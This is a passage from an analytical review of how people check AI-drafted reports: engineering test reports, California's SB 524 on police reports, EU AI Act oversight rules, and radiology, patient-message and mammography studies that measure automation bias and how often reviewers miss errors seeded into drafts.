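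One engineer also said, "The more you go down the chain, the less time they have," so the approver, whose decision counts most, may have the least time to check. Eight interviews at one company cannot show how common this is. Still, three people named on a report may not have checked the same thing, and each may assume that another looked at the files.

Provenance links would solve the problem of finding the files. GKN already has a useful safeguard, because it cannot release a report that cites an unreleased file, which could still change. Neither measure gives the approver more time. Söderqvist and Mare also built review tools with GPT-4 and other models of the time. The tools that found a high share of the errors in a test report also produced a lot of false feedback, which someone would have had to sort through.

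AI drafts could put more pressure on reviewers if the drafts are weakest where checking takes longest. *Automatic Engineering Report Generation Using Multi-Agent Systems and Large Language Models* (Nihlstrand and Lundberg, 2025), another Chalmers thesis, tested a system that writes reports on truck tests at Volvo from largely unstructured data. Human evaluators found its text fluent and well organised, but its analysis was shallower and its interpretation of the data less accurate than an engineer's. A reviewer short of time will probably notice bad structure sooner than a misread test result.

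### What California requires of a police report

Police officers can now have software draft their reports from body-camera recordings or dictation. These drafts come from speech and video rather than structured data, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a nitrate report would be. The law is relevant here because its rules on signing and record-keeping are unusually specific.

California's SB 524, which became section 13663 of the Penal Code, requires every police agency to have a policy for reports written with AI. Under that policy, each such report must name each program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The disclosure must appear on every page or in the body of the text.

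The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts in it are true and correct. This is a stronger statement than the one on a clinical trial report, where the signatory vouches for accuracy to the best of their knowledge. It also separates the review from the accuracy of the facts, which a laboratory authorisation combines, but the evidence for the review is still the officer's word.

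The agency also has to keep, for as long as it keeps the report:

- the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI alone produced
- an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it used.

The audit trail lets a defence lawyer find the right recording, but the law does not require links from sentences in the report to moments in the recording. Someone who doubts a sentence may have to search an hour of video. The law also does not require the agency to log whether the officer watched the footage again before signing. The section sets no penalty of its own for signing an unread report, although other laws may apply.

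### The dispute over deleted drafts

The rule on first drafts responds to products that did not keep them. Axon, a large supplier of police equipment, designed its Draft One software not to store the original draft. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. Prosecutors generally have to give relevant material to the defence, so every stored draft is another document to find, disclose and argue about. Axon also stresses that an officer reviews and approves each report. On this view, the signed version is the officer's account, and a discarded draft has the same status as a sentence the officer typed and deleted.

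Supporters of the software also say it could save time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigned for the law, argues that the design hides which parts of a report the software wrote. If an officer blamed the software for a false statement, nobody could tell whether the software had written it. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the law on due process grounds, warning that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

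An invented case shows what a stored draft can add. A witness on the recording says that a man had no knife, but a passing lorry makes the words hard to hear:

| First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| "had a knife" | "had a knife" | The software made the error and the officer left it in |
| "had no knife" | "had a knife" | The officer changed a correct statement |
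| "had a knife" | "had no knife" | The officer corrected the error |

Without the draft, the first two cases look identical, although one points to a missed error and the other possibly to a false report. The third is good evidence that the officer checked at least that sentence. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because an officer could leave a correct draft unchanged after reading it carefully or without reading it at all.

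The law partly addresses Axon's concern by providing that a draft does not count as an officer's statement, so a lawyer should not be able to present a corrected machine error as a change in the officer's story. Disclosure still takes extra work, but the work seems small compared with the benefit of being able to trace a false sentence to its origin. A laboratory could easily adopt the same practice, since its drafts are short and raise fewer privacy questions.

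### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals with the reviewer's attention more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

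Awareness is a modest requirement. A maker might try to meet it with an on-screen warning and a training course, neither of which would show whether reviewers find errors. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The draft Annex 22 for medicine factories would demand more, because it would require companies to monitor their reviewers' consistency.

Article 14 would also not cover many reporting systems, because it applies only to those the Act classes as high-risk. Software that drafts radiology reports could qualify if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not report writing in general. A program that only turns a recording into a narrative may therefore fall outside the list, while one that rates a witness's credibility would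 probably be on it. The list also includes safety components in the water supply, but a tool that puts a laboratory's nitrate results into words is unlikely to count as one. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

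### Responsibility or blame

Supporters of a required signature can argue that someone who understands the subject has to answer for the report. The chemist knows what 54 ± 6 means, can ask for a repeat sample and can refuse to sign. The officer was at the scene and remembers things the camera did not record. A software company has neither kind of knowledge. If nobody had to sign, each person involved could assume that someone else had checked, and an injured party would have nobody to question.

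The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also points to the automation, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand.

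The right description of a signatory depends on what that person could have done. A chemist with three results, links to the records and an afternoon to check them has real control, and it is fair to hold her responsible for a wrong number. An approver at the end of GKN's chain, with a hundred-page report and files in an unknown folder, has much less control. The quality staff who approved risk ratings one at a time had almost no control over an error that was visible only across several months of ratings.

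Seeded errors could help decide such cases by showing how often other reviewers find similar mistakes. If competent colleagues with the same time and tools would usually have missed the mistake, blaming the signatory will do little to prevent another, but the signatory has more to explain if nearly all of them would have found it.

The rules also assign responsibility differently. Under ISO/IEC 17025, one person authorises the report, but the laboratory is responsible for all the information in it except what the customer supplied. The organisation that chooses the software and sets the workload therefore has a reason to make careful review possible. SB 524 requires the officer to vouch for the facts and the agency that bought the software to keep the records. The stored draft can protect the officer as well as the accused, because it can show that a false sentence came from the software.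 That would not excuse the officer for signing it, but the agency and the supplier would also have an error to explain.

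## Radiology: reports drafted by AI and signed by a radiologist

A radiology report describes what an X-ray or scan shows, and other doctors rely on it to decide on treatment. Normally a radiologist looks at the images and dictates the text, often by editing a template that describes a healthy patient. With AI drafting, a model writes a first version before the radiologist opens the case. The radiologist then checks the draft against the images, edits it and signs it, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's report.

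The source of a radiology report is an image rather than structured data, so the evidence in this field applies only indirectly to a report like the one on the three wells. The chemist can open well A's record and find 42, but the radiologist has no record showing whether there is fluid around the left lung. Even if a link opened the right image and marked the right spot, the radiologist would still have to decide whether the pale area is fluid, so checking a sentence takes much the same skill as writing it.

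Experts also disagree about whether a report is accurate. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at Northwestern University rated the accuracy of finished X-ray reports. Raters who scored the same reports were unanimous on only 61.4% of them.

Templates can also turn an omission into a false statement. They contain lines such as "No pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lung, and if the model misses the fluid, the line stays in the draft. The error is similar to TRACER's false statements that a patient had received no medication.

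### Twenty CT scans with seeded errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran an early test of drafted reports, some with deliberate errors. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a normal template for half the scans and from a draft for the other half. GPT-4 simulated the AI drafts from the scans' original reports rather than from the images. The researchers then used GPT-4 to add one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding, to half of the drafts.

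Readers took a median of 573 seconds per report with the template and 435 seconds with a draft, a reduction of 24%. One reader's median fell from 678 seconds to 356, while the other two readers' medians fell by only 42 and 25 seconds.

Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The average was 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, and the difference was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time "without compromising diagnostic accuracy, even in the presence of AI errors".

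The study is too small to support the claim about accuracy. It compared 30 reports written from drafts with 29 written from the template, after a recording error removed one, and the averages correspond to about 8 and 11 errors in total. If the reports were independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference would be:

(0.27 − 0.38) ± 1.96 × √(0.52² / 30 + 0.78² / 29) = −0.11 ± 0.34

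(0.52 and 0.78 are the standard deviations.) The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit, but also with 0.23 more errors per report, 60% more than with the template. A study would need about 700 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 errors per report.

Even a larger comparison of totals would not show how well the readers checked the drafts. A draft might help a reader notice one finding and mislead them about another, and the two effects would cancel out. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the seeded errors the readers removed.

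The display may have made some errors easier to find than others. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, so an invented nodule would stand out, while a missed one would leave an ordinary line of the template with no highlight.

Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded the company. They call the study a pilot and acknowledge the need for a larger trial. Still, their ties to the company are a reason to want an independent replication, especially since one person counted all the errors and the authors don't report whether that person knew which reports had started as drafts.

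### How good the drafts are

Most research in this field evaluates the draft, not the signed report. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies. In 66, a model generated text without a clinician's involvement, and only 15 studied clinicians who used the model's text while drafting. They found no study with a low risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence on acceptance, preference, safety and workload as very low.

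One of the largest comparisons in the review comes from Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. Readers assessed chest X-ray reports by a model and by radiologists, giving 8,580 ratings for each:

| Rating | Model's reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Contains a finding that is not there | 11.3% | 9.7% |
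| Misses a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

The model did slightly worse on each measure. But nobody had corrected its reports, so these figures describe the drafts a radiologist would receive, not the reports they would sign. The figures also provide less information than 8,580 separate patients would, because the ratings include repeated assessments of the same material. The readers rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports too, another sign that experts often disagree about an image.

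Drafts can be much weaker for other examinations. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026), a qualified radiologist rated reports on MRI scans of the lower spine without knowing who had written them. The language model's conclusions had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the radiologist's.

At Northwestern, the amount of editing also varied by body part. The words radiologists replaced, added or deleted came to a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, so the figures measure how much work a draft needed rather than how many errors it contained.

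The Northwestern study comes closer to counting dangerous omissions in its analysis of pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall can make the lung collapse. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to contact the patient's clinicians. Software that searched the model's drafts flagged 24 of the 33. The other nine drafts contained a statement that there was no significant pneumothorax, so anyone who had signed them unchanged would have signed a false statement. Eight of the nine were hard cases, which the radiologists themselves called small, suspected or uncertain.

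People miss such findings too. One Northwestern patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The best argument for this technology is that a draft can mention a finding the radiologist would have missed, so counting the model's errors does not fully measure its value.

### Less time per report

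The Northwestern researchers studied daily practice at 12 hospitals, comparing 11,980 X-ray reports written with drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the tool. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, followed 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, where one junior radiologist reported on each X-ray with a draft and another without. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment by Hong's group in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts.

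| Study | Seconds without a draft | Seconds with a draft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT (median) | 573 | 435 | 24% |
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, all X-rays (mean) | 189.2 | 159.8 | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues, chest X-rays (mean) | 147.6 | 120.6 | 18% |
| Five radiologists in Health Imaging, chest X-rays | 34.2 | 19.8 | 42% |

Drafts do not always save time. Huang, Zhu and Ni cite an experiment in which a model wrote only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Editing the model's text took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds in the radiologist baseline.

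When only the total time per report is recorded, a shorter time also does not show which part of the work the radiologist cut. Less dictation would be a clear gain, but the radiologist may also have spent less time looking at the images. The same doubt applies to a trial described in Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Interpretation times fell by about a quarter, and physicians accepted more of the AI's reports as the trial went on. They may have learned when the model was reliable or become less careful.

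### Errors left after signing

Northwestern provides the best evidence on signed reports because its radiologists used AI drafts for real patients. Other radiologists rated 800 of the signed reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

They also counted addenda, the corrections a radiologist adds after signing, and found 17 among the reports written with drafts and 16 among the earlier ones. These similar counts are weak evidence that the drafts added no errors, because an addendum appears only if someone notices the error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual error rate in radiology reports at 3% to 5%. At that rate, about 360 to 600 of the 11,980 earlier reports would have contained an error, but there were only 16 addenda.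 The drafts could have caused dozens of additional errors without much effect on the number of addenda.

The study was not randomised either. Radiologists selected the draft as a template in their reporting software, so they may have used it more for easy cases. The finished reports were about as good as before, but because nobody had seeded errors in the drafts, the results do not show how often radiologists corrected a wrong one.

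Bai and colleagues measured the quality of junior radiologists' reports before a senior radiologist revised and finalised each one and the hospital issued it. Experts gave the reports a mean quality score of 4.36 with AI drafts and 4.12 without. The scores suggest that drafts help less experienced readers, but they do not measure the errors that remained after the senior radiologist's revision.

In the experiment with five radiologists, drafts made the readers more alike. According to MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, the results were:

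| | Range without drafts | Range with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of abnormalities found) | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity (share of normal cases called normal) | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The weakest readers found many more abnormalities, a substantial benefit. But the reader who had correctly identified 93.4% of normal cases identified at most 87.3% with drafts, so that reader's false alarms roughly doubled. The draft may have shifted both good and poor readers towards its answers. To test this, researchers would have to separately analyse the cases where the draft was wrong, as others have done with wrong suggestions in mammography.

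### A second model as proofreader

A hospital can also have a language model check the report before the radiologist signs it. Yi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and several radiologists 200 reports with deliberately inserted errors, such as missing words or left and right swapped. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less experienced radiologists 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest person took 25.1.

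These reports were written in prose, but the type of error still mattered. In another experiment that Yi and colleagues cite, models found numerical errors most easily (88%) and interpretation errors least easily (70%).

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese reports, first on reports with seeded errors and then on real ones. In 100 reports with 64 seeded errors, it found 60.9% with a plain prompt and 84.4% when the prompt included six example reports. Two senior radiologists found 84.4% and 93.8% of the same errors, and two trainees found just over half.

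The researchers then ran it on 800 real reports that no senior colleague had yet checked. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of them (56.5%). The most common type was omission, with 56 cases, such as a finding that the report describes but leaves out of its impression. This result is useful because the original radiologists had not caught these errors.

Shen and colleagues give 14.6% (117 of 800) as the overall error rate, but this counts only the faulty reports that the model found. They do not report how many it missed. If it found 84.4% of all faulty reports, as it did with the seeded errors, it would have missed about 22.

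### What false alarms cost

A checker that does well in a test can produce mostly false alarms in a hospital, because errors are much rarer there. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty reports and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones:

| In 1,000 reports | Test with 500 faulty reports | Hospital with 40 faulty reports |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged | 400 | 32 |
| Sound reports flagged | 25 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94% | 40% |

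The checker is equally good in both columns. Real systems can do worse. Yi and colleagues cite one in which only 6.3% of the flags were correct. Adding separate steps to extract the relevant statements and verify each suspected error raised this to 15.9%, which still means about five false alarms for every real error flagged.

The immediate effect of a false alarm is that someone has to spend time rereading the report. In Shen and colleagues' study, finding 117 faulty reports meant 90 unnecessary checks. They argue that radiologists can dismiss a false alarm quickly and that the process is still faster than proofreading by hand. However, their timings (92 seconds per report for the model, against 109 for the fastest radiologist) leave out the time a radiologist then spends checking the flags.

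As with overly strict number checks, radiologists may learn to ignore the warnings. If they instead accept every suggestion, they may spoil a correct report. Shen and colleagues found that this risk was limited in their sample. None of the false alarms introduced content absent from the original report, and 17 of the 90 suggested something useful, such as a clearer conclusion. The most serious false alarms mostly proposed adding unimportant observations to the impression.

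Shen and colleagues see it as an advantage that radiologists could just confirm or reject the model's flags instead of searching for errors. That would save effort but risk automation bias, because radiologists might give little attention to a report without flags. It would be safer for the radiologist to finish checking the report before seeing the flags.

There is some evidence that proofreading software helps in practice. Yi and colleagues report that the rate of errors in meaning fell from 4.19% to 0.85% after one hospital system introduced a checker trained on 1.4 million Chinese reports. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

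### Errors that a text-only checker cannot see

A checker that receives only the report can find contradictions within the text, but it cannot compare the text with the image. Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture of the left wrist:

| Findings section | Impression | Can a text-only checker find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture of the left wrist | Fracture of the right wrist | Yes, because the sides differ |
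| Fracture of the left wrist | No abnormality | Yes, because the fracture is missing from the impression |
| Fracture of the right wrist | Fracture of the right wrist | No, because the report is consistent |
| No fracture | No abnormality | No, because the report is consistent |

The last two errors are probably the more dangerous ones, because another doctor who reads the report will not notice them either. They resemble the technician's typing error in well A's record, which left the claim and the record in agreement. DeepSeek-R1 found all 12 seeded omissions in one of Shen and colleagues' tests, but that result does not measure whether it can detect fractures that a radiologist overlooked on the X-ray.

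A checker that also receives the image can look for these errors. Yi and colleagues describe a prototype called ATARI. Kathait and colleagues tested it on 898 reports that a commercial tool had flagged for possibly confusing left and right. ATARI classified 97.4% correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it also used the images. The images may be more useful than this small gain indicates, because the description suggests that the commercial tool worked from the wording, in which case it would have flagged few reports that named the wrong side consistently.

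A checker that also reads the X-ray has to interpret it, as the drafting model did, and can miss the same small pneumothorax. If one model does both jobs, it probably will. A hospital could use a different model for the check, or have the radiologist read the images before opening the draft. Reading the images first would give the most independent check, but would probably lose some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

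## Replies to patients and dictated notes: errors that remained after a physician's review

Unlike the radiology studies, a simulation with American primary care physicians measured how many wrong drafts the physicians corrected. The drafts were replies to patients, which are free text rather than reports from structured data, so the evidence is again indirect.

### Eighteen drafts, four of them wrong

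In many American health systems, patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and a language model can draft the reply. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 practising physicians to review 18 such drafts and edit them where necessary. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts:

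- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no mention that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a summary by epocrates. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four errors. These counts imply that physicians missed an average of at least 67.5% of the faulty drafts, while PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports 66.6%. The difference between the two figures is less than one miss in 80 reviews, so "two thirds" is a fair description.

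Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. In a log of edits, those physicians would have appeared to have checked the reply.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and the same was true of other errors. They found that language models, by contrast, are much worse at noticing omissions than other errors.

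Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have made the physicians less vigilant. Testing that would require varying the share of faulty drafts, which they did not do.

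The researchers chose the four errors behind this result, so two thirds is not a general rate for physicians. The setting could also have affected the result, because physicians may take less care when no real patient will read the reply, or more care when they know that researchers will read it.

### Replies written without a draft

Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project describes a comparison group that replied without AI drafts. The simulation therefore shows that the physicians' review did not remove most of the errors, but not that the drafts made the replies worse. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

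*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include such a comparison. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, again in free text. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced. They rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times, edited drafts 7 times, and drafts revised by instruction 5 times.

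The drafts seem to have helped here. Part of the reason may be that the edited answers were longer, averaging 335 characters against 90 for those written from scratch. One answer with a poor safety rating told patients that they did not need complete bed rest and could resume their daily activities, without mentioning any precautions. The questions were also routine, and the researchers had not deliberately added errors to the drafts.

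The surgeons still showed signs of automation bias. One said he would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left "1 week" in the draft because it was "not completely wrong".

Comparing AI drafts with unaided notes also helps show how serious an omission is. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment. Six physicians had written notes on the same cases by hand. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes on the cases with omissions, the physician left out the same item as the AI, so the missing items were probably not very important. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and the least experienced one left it in. This result is much better than the one in Biro's simulation, but it concerns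 a single error.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

Some of the most favourable figures for human review come from dictated medical notes. In *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from consultations, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) credit human review with reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, as reported by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*.

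Zhou and colleagues followed 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

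| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 427, or 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of the 41 that remained. Comparing the two groups on these figures is unfair because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easier errors. They also worked from the recording and edited text for a living.

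But the 7.8% is a poor guide to how many errors would remain if a physician were the only reviewer of an AI draft. If the physicians had missed the same share of the original 468 errors, about 240 would have remained, although they would probably have caught the obvious ones more often.

Some physicians also overlooked obvious errors. When a transcriptionist could not understand a word, they typed question marks around a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Some signatories would probably also leave SymGen's "undefined" in a report.

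The time before signing is also poor evidence of careful reading, because it includes the time the note sat unread. The median was 23 hours and 25 minutes, and the longest was 146 days.

### What editing costs

Reviewing a draft also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a university news story about an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not measure editing time, and no clinician edited its drafts. It used 144,000 of the conversations for training and tested drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. A language model trained for the purpose compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated how much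 text the clinician would have to add or delete.

By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with writing the reply from scratch, slightly more than the 24% reduction from using another clinician's reply. The measure treats every difference from one clinician's reply as a necessary edit, so a draft can score low without being wrong.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while such questions appeared in 2% of replies from models without special prompts or training, a difference that could matter for safety. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked whether the draft's statements were true might not have thought to ask that.

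Studies that timed physicians have had mixed results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in daily practice in which AI drafts increased reading time and did not change reply time. Researchers at New York University found that replies took about 7% less time with drafts, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

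The eye surgeons in India were much faster with an editable draft, averaging 28 seconds instead of 52. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each. So nearly all the time saved came from drafts the surgeons accepted unchanged, which they may also have checked least.

Even a good draft may save no time if a physician checks everything in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. The review took as long as before because they still had to verify the whole report.

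### A better draft or a better reviewer

If each faulty draft contains one error, the number of errors left after signing is:

errors left = reports × draft error rate × missed share

The draft error rate is the share of drafts with an error, and the missed share is the share of those errors that the signatory leaves in. A draft error rate of 10% is plausible for some tools. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners who used AI to write their notes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. The true rate would be higher, because they could not report the errors they missed.

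For 1,000 reports, with invented figures for the missed share:

| | Faulty drafts | Missed share | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Better draft | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Better reviewer | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Better draft, less vigilant reviewer | 50 | 80% | 40 |

Halving the number of errors in the drafts reduces the errors left after review as much as halving the share that reviewers miss. But if reviewers come to trust the better drafts and miss twice the share of errors, as many errors will remain as before.

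A fall in vigilance does the most damage where reviewers are good. A reviewer who goes from missing 10% of errors to missing 50% cancels out a fivefold reduction in draft errors. Biro's physicians already missed about two thirds, so halving the errors in the drafts would have left fewer errors after review even if the physicians had then missed every one. Where review is already weak, better drafts are therefore a safer way to reduce errors.

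The share of errors that the reviewer misses can also rise even if she is as careful as before. Suppose 100 faulty drafts consist of 50 with wrong numbers, of which she misses 10, and 50 with omissions, of which she misses 30. If rendering removes all the wrong numbers, the errors left in signed reports fall from 40 to 30, but the missed share rises from 40% to 60%. A laboratory that adopts rendering should therefore measure the missed share separately for each type of error.

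### Measuring the missed share with seeded errors

Seeded errors can provide that measurement in daily work. Occasionally, software would change a correct draft of the nitrate report, for example by writing 24 instead of 42 for well A, and keep the original. The chemist would review the draft as usual. When she signed, the software would hold the report back, record whether she had corrected the number, and show her the error.

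The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers correct 60 real errors in 1,000 reports and miss 40% of the seeded ones, the 60 are probably about 60% of the total:

real errors in the drafts = 60 / (1 − 0.40) = 100

About 40 errors would then remain in the signed reports. With 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the missed share is roughly 30% to 50%, so between 26 and 60 errors could remain. A chemist who signs 50 reports a week, one of them seeded, would need about two years to reach 100 seeded errors. Results for a whole team would be useful much sooner than one person's.

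The estimate works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Realistic omissions are harder to seed than wrong digits. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. For example, deleting the sentence on well A but leaving its value in a summary table would make the omission too easy to notice.

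Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully, so the measured share of missed errors could be too low. Their extra care is a benefit if the test continues and they stay alert, but a one-off test would make normal review look better than it is. Reviewers might also flag anything doubtful to be safe, so the laboratory should also count how often they "correct" statements that were right.

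The worst risk is that a planted error reaches the customer. The software should block the altered version from release, and the chemist should review the original before it goes out. The altered draft should also be labelled in the archive, or an investigator might later mistake the planted error for one the language model made. For urgent messages to patients, even a short delay could be dangerous, so a clinic should plant errors only in copies of closed cases. Physicians might, however, recognise these as tests and take more care with them than with a real message.

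Managers may also want to use the results to rank or punish staff. With only a few planted errors per person, much of the difference between two signatories would be chance. Staff who expected punishment would have a reason to warn each other about the planted errors, and the measured share would then no longer reflect how they review ordinary reports.

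## Mammography and other image reading: experts shown wrong AI suggestions

When a physician leaves an error in a drafted reply, it is hard to tell whether they overlooked it or believed it. Experiments with medical images make this easier, because researchers can show an expert the same image with and without an AI suggestion and measure how much the suggestion changes their judgement. Images are not structured data, so the percentages from these experiments do not apply to laboratory reports, but the kinds of mistakes experts make are more likely to carry over.

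### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale from 1 to 5 on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

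| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced reader therefore gave two or three correct ratings on average, and a very experienced reader gave five or six. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a finding look more dangerous than it was.

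The table compares different mammograms, not the same mammograms with and without AI. Correct suggestions helped the ratings in the middle column, and the 12 mammograms in the last column may have been harder. The drop is so large that wrong advice must explain much of it, but probably not all.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about ordinary practice. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and a real product's errors might be easier or harder to notice. The readings also had no consequences for a patient, as Sánchez points out, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

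Building trust first was partly realistic, since radiologists also come to trust a real system that is usually right. But ten correct suggestions in a row give them very little experience with it. A radiologist who has used a system for a year might trust it more, or might have learned where it fails.

The share of wrong suggestions, 30% of the last 40, is far higher than for systems in clinical use. This exaggerates the total harm. If a very experienced reader responded in the same way to a system that was wrong in only 2% of cases, their overall accuracy would be much higher:

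30% wrong: 0.70 × 82.3 + 0.30 × 45.5 = 71.3%

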